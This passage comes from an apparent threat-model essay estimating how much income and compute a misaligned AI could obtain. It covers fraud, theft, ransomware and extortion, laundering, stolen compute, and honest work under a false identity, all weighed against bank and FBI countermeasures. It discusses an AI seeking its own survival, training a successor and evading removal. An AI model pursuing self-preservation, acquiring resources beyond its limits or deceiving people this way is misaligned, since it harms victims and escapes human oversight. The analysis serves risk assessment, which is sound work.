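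The range of estimates is narrower in compute than in income if larger buyers have to pay more per GPU. At $2.74 an hour, $1.7 million would rent about 70 H100s for a year, and a buyer that small might pay close to the market price. The $3.7 billion would rent about 155,000 at that price, but only about 39,000 if the AI had to pay four times as much, assuming it could find enough willing sellers. The higher income would then buy about 560 times as much compute as the lower one, rather than the 2,250 times it would buy at the same price.

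Even the low estimate would be enough for an AI whose only goal is to survive, since seventy H100s could run well over a thousand instances of a cheap open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b. The gap between the low and high estimates matters a great deal if the AI aims to train a stronger successor, because a run on 10,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $59 million.

### Why a market total is not one newcomer's income

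Market share would still limit what the AI could earn, even if it could do everything a fraudster does and run unlimited copies of itself. If fraud earns $100 billion a year, that total is the combined income of a great many groups, each with its own accounts, launderers, languages and lists of contacts. To earn it, the AI would have to replace nearly all of them at once, and the total would have to stay the same while it did.

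Suppose 1,000 equal rings take in $10 billion a year, or $10 million each. An AI the size of one ring could reasonably expect to earn about $10 million, since its arrival would hardly affect the others. An AI as large as all 1,000 rings together would earn half the total, or $5 billion if the total stayed the same. But if banks responded by blocking more payments and the total fell to $6 billion, the AI would earn $3 billion. If it found victims that the rings had ignored and the total rose to $15 billion, it would earn $7.5 billion. We can't tell from the original $10 billion which of these would happen.

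Past fraud totals reflect the costs, risks and defences that fraudsters faced. They leave out frauds that weren't worth a worker's time or that people avoided for fear of prison, so they understate what an AI could take if nobody responded to it.

However, past fraud losses don't measure how much a bank would let criminals take, because the bank would strengthen its defences if losses rose. Banks tolerate some fraud because stopping it costs money and annoys honest customers. For example, a check on new payees might cost a bank $30 million a year and prevent 10% of its fraud losses. If the bank loses $200 million a year, the check would save only $20 million, so the bank does without it. If an AI doubled the losses to $400 million, the check would save $40 million and be worth adding.

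The FBI's success in freezing payments suggests that the response to fraud could be stronger. Its team handled only 3,900 cases in a year when the FBI received more than a million complaints. Many complaints arrive too late to freeze anything or involve too little money, so the team couldn't match its 58% across all of them. But a large new source of fraud would give governments a reason to pay for a larger team and banks a reason to hold payments longer. Defenders could also use more scambaiting agents like those Satyam and colleagues simulated.

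Such changes take time, because banks have to notice a pattern, agree on a remedy and install it. Laws take longer still. An AI that grew very quickly might earn a lot before the new defences were ready. Present fraud totals are therefore a better guide to what a large AI could take in its first weeks than to what it could take each year for a decade. The opposite is true of a small AI, which might earn a steady income for years because it never takes enough to prompt a special response.

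### Theft and extortion

Besides committing fraud, an AI that ignores the law could steal directly or extort money. Fraud statistics would leave out much of this theft and extortion.

The FBI's figures suggest that fraud statistics omit little by leaving out other internet crimes. Adding every other crime in the FBI's 2025 total to the $17.7 billion lost to fraud raises the sum by only 18%. Help Net Security reports that the FBI received 89,129 complaints about extortion, more than about investment scams. But extortion isn't among the ten costliest crimes on the FBI's list, and the tenth cost victims $282 million, so the average reported loss to extortion was at most about $3,200. It was probably this low because many of the people who were threatened paid nothing.

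Ransomware victims reported even smaller losses, $32.3 million across more than 3,600 complaints to the FBI in 2025. According to Security Point Break, the FBI considers these losses understated because many victims leave out downtime and repairs. Those costs add to the harm but not to the criminals' income, so they are no reason to raise an estimate of that income. Secret ransom payments are a better reason, because they may not appear in the FBI's figures at all.

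Large thefts are too rare for a single year's total, or a yearly average, to describe them well. The $3.5 billion of bitcoin that hackers took from Prince Group in 2020 was nearly four times as much as Americans reported losing to romance scams in all of 2025. Unlike a fraud ring, an AI that was good at breaking into computer systems could earn nothing for long periods and then make one enormous gain.

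But the same case shows that stolen money can be hard to spend. If the bitcoin the US government later said it held is the stolen bitcoin, the thieves spent hardly any of it.

An AI that committed several kinds of crime would also earn less than the sum of what each could bring in alone. Ransom payments and stolen coins need laundering, like the proceeds of fraud, and often by the same people. Every crime also gives someone a reason to look for the AI, and a company that has lost $10 million can afford better investigators than a family that has lost $10,000. If the AI is already limited by how much its launderers can handle or how fast it can replace lost copies, income from extortion would mostly replace income from fraud rather than add to it.

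Stolen compute is an exception, because the AI can use it directly. An estimate based on fraud could therefore understate how much usable compute an AI could get if it were better at stealing access to machines than at deceiving people.

### Would honest work pay better?

To run a fraud business at scale, an AI would need to hold thousands of conversations, keep records, manage contractors and adapt when something stopped working, all skills that companies pay for. In Becker's model, an offender has no better use for the time, which may be false for an AI this capable. Many workers in scam compounds cannot choose other work, so their presence there doesn't show that fraud is the best-paid use of their abilities.

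Some earlier figures allow a rough comparison between fraud and honest work. An AI that could replace 15 lost copies a week, and lost one for every 100 frauds, could commit at most 1,500 frauds a week. At $70 each, they would bring in $105,000. Suppose each instance costs $1 an hour to run and could do honest work for $5 an hour. Working around the clock, each would earn $672 a week after running costs, so about 156 instances would match the fraud. Satisfied customers would also have no reason to get the instances removed.

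The $5 is a made-up figure, and the AI might not be able to keep charging that much. If an instance costs $1 an hour to run, competitors offering similar work from similar models will push the price down towards $1. At $1.50 an hour, the AI would need 1,250 instances, and enough customers for them, to earn the same amount. Profits from fraud could stay higher because honest companies don't compete there, although fraud rings with their own AI tools would push them down too. An AI much better than any model on the market could charge more, because its customers couldn't get the same work elsewhere.

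Fraud also requires less reliability than honest work, because a fraudster has to convince the victim only until the money arrives, while a customer who pays for software will notice if it doesn't work. Agents did badly on the freelance projects in the 2025 Remote Labor Index, so an AI at that time could have been competent at scams even though it was very bad at contract work. Models have improved since, and each gain in reliability should raise their honest earnings more than their earnings from a three-message scam.

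Commercial models already do a great deal of honest work, but their developers receive the money. To keep what it earned from such work, a misaligned AI would need its own customers and an account in someone's name. It would probably have to lie about who was doing the work, and it would still have to pass identity checks. But customers who receive good work seldom investigate the contractor, so the AI could keep its accounts for longer than if it committed fraud, and it wouldn't have to hide the source of its money nearly as carefully.

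An AI might build a good reputation through honest work and then use it for one large fraud, as the sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulated market planned to do in their final rounds. But an AI with a profitable business and years ahead of it would lose a lot by cheating its customers. Being willing to break the law might add very little to such an AI's income, and fraud statistics would be the wrong basis for estimating that income.
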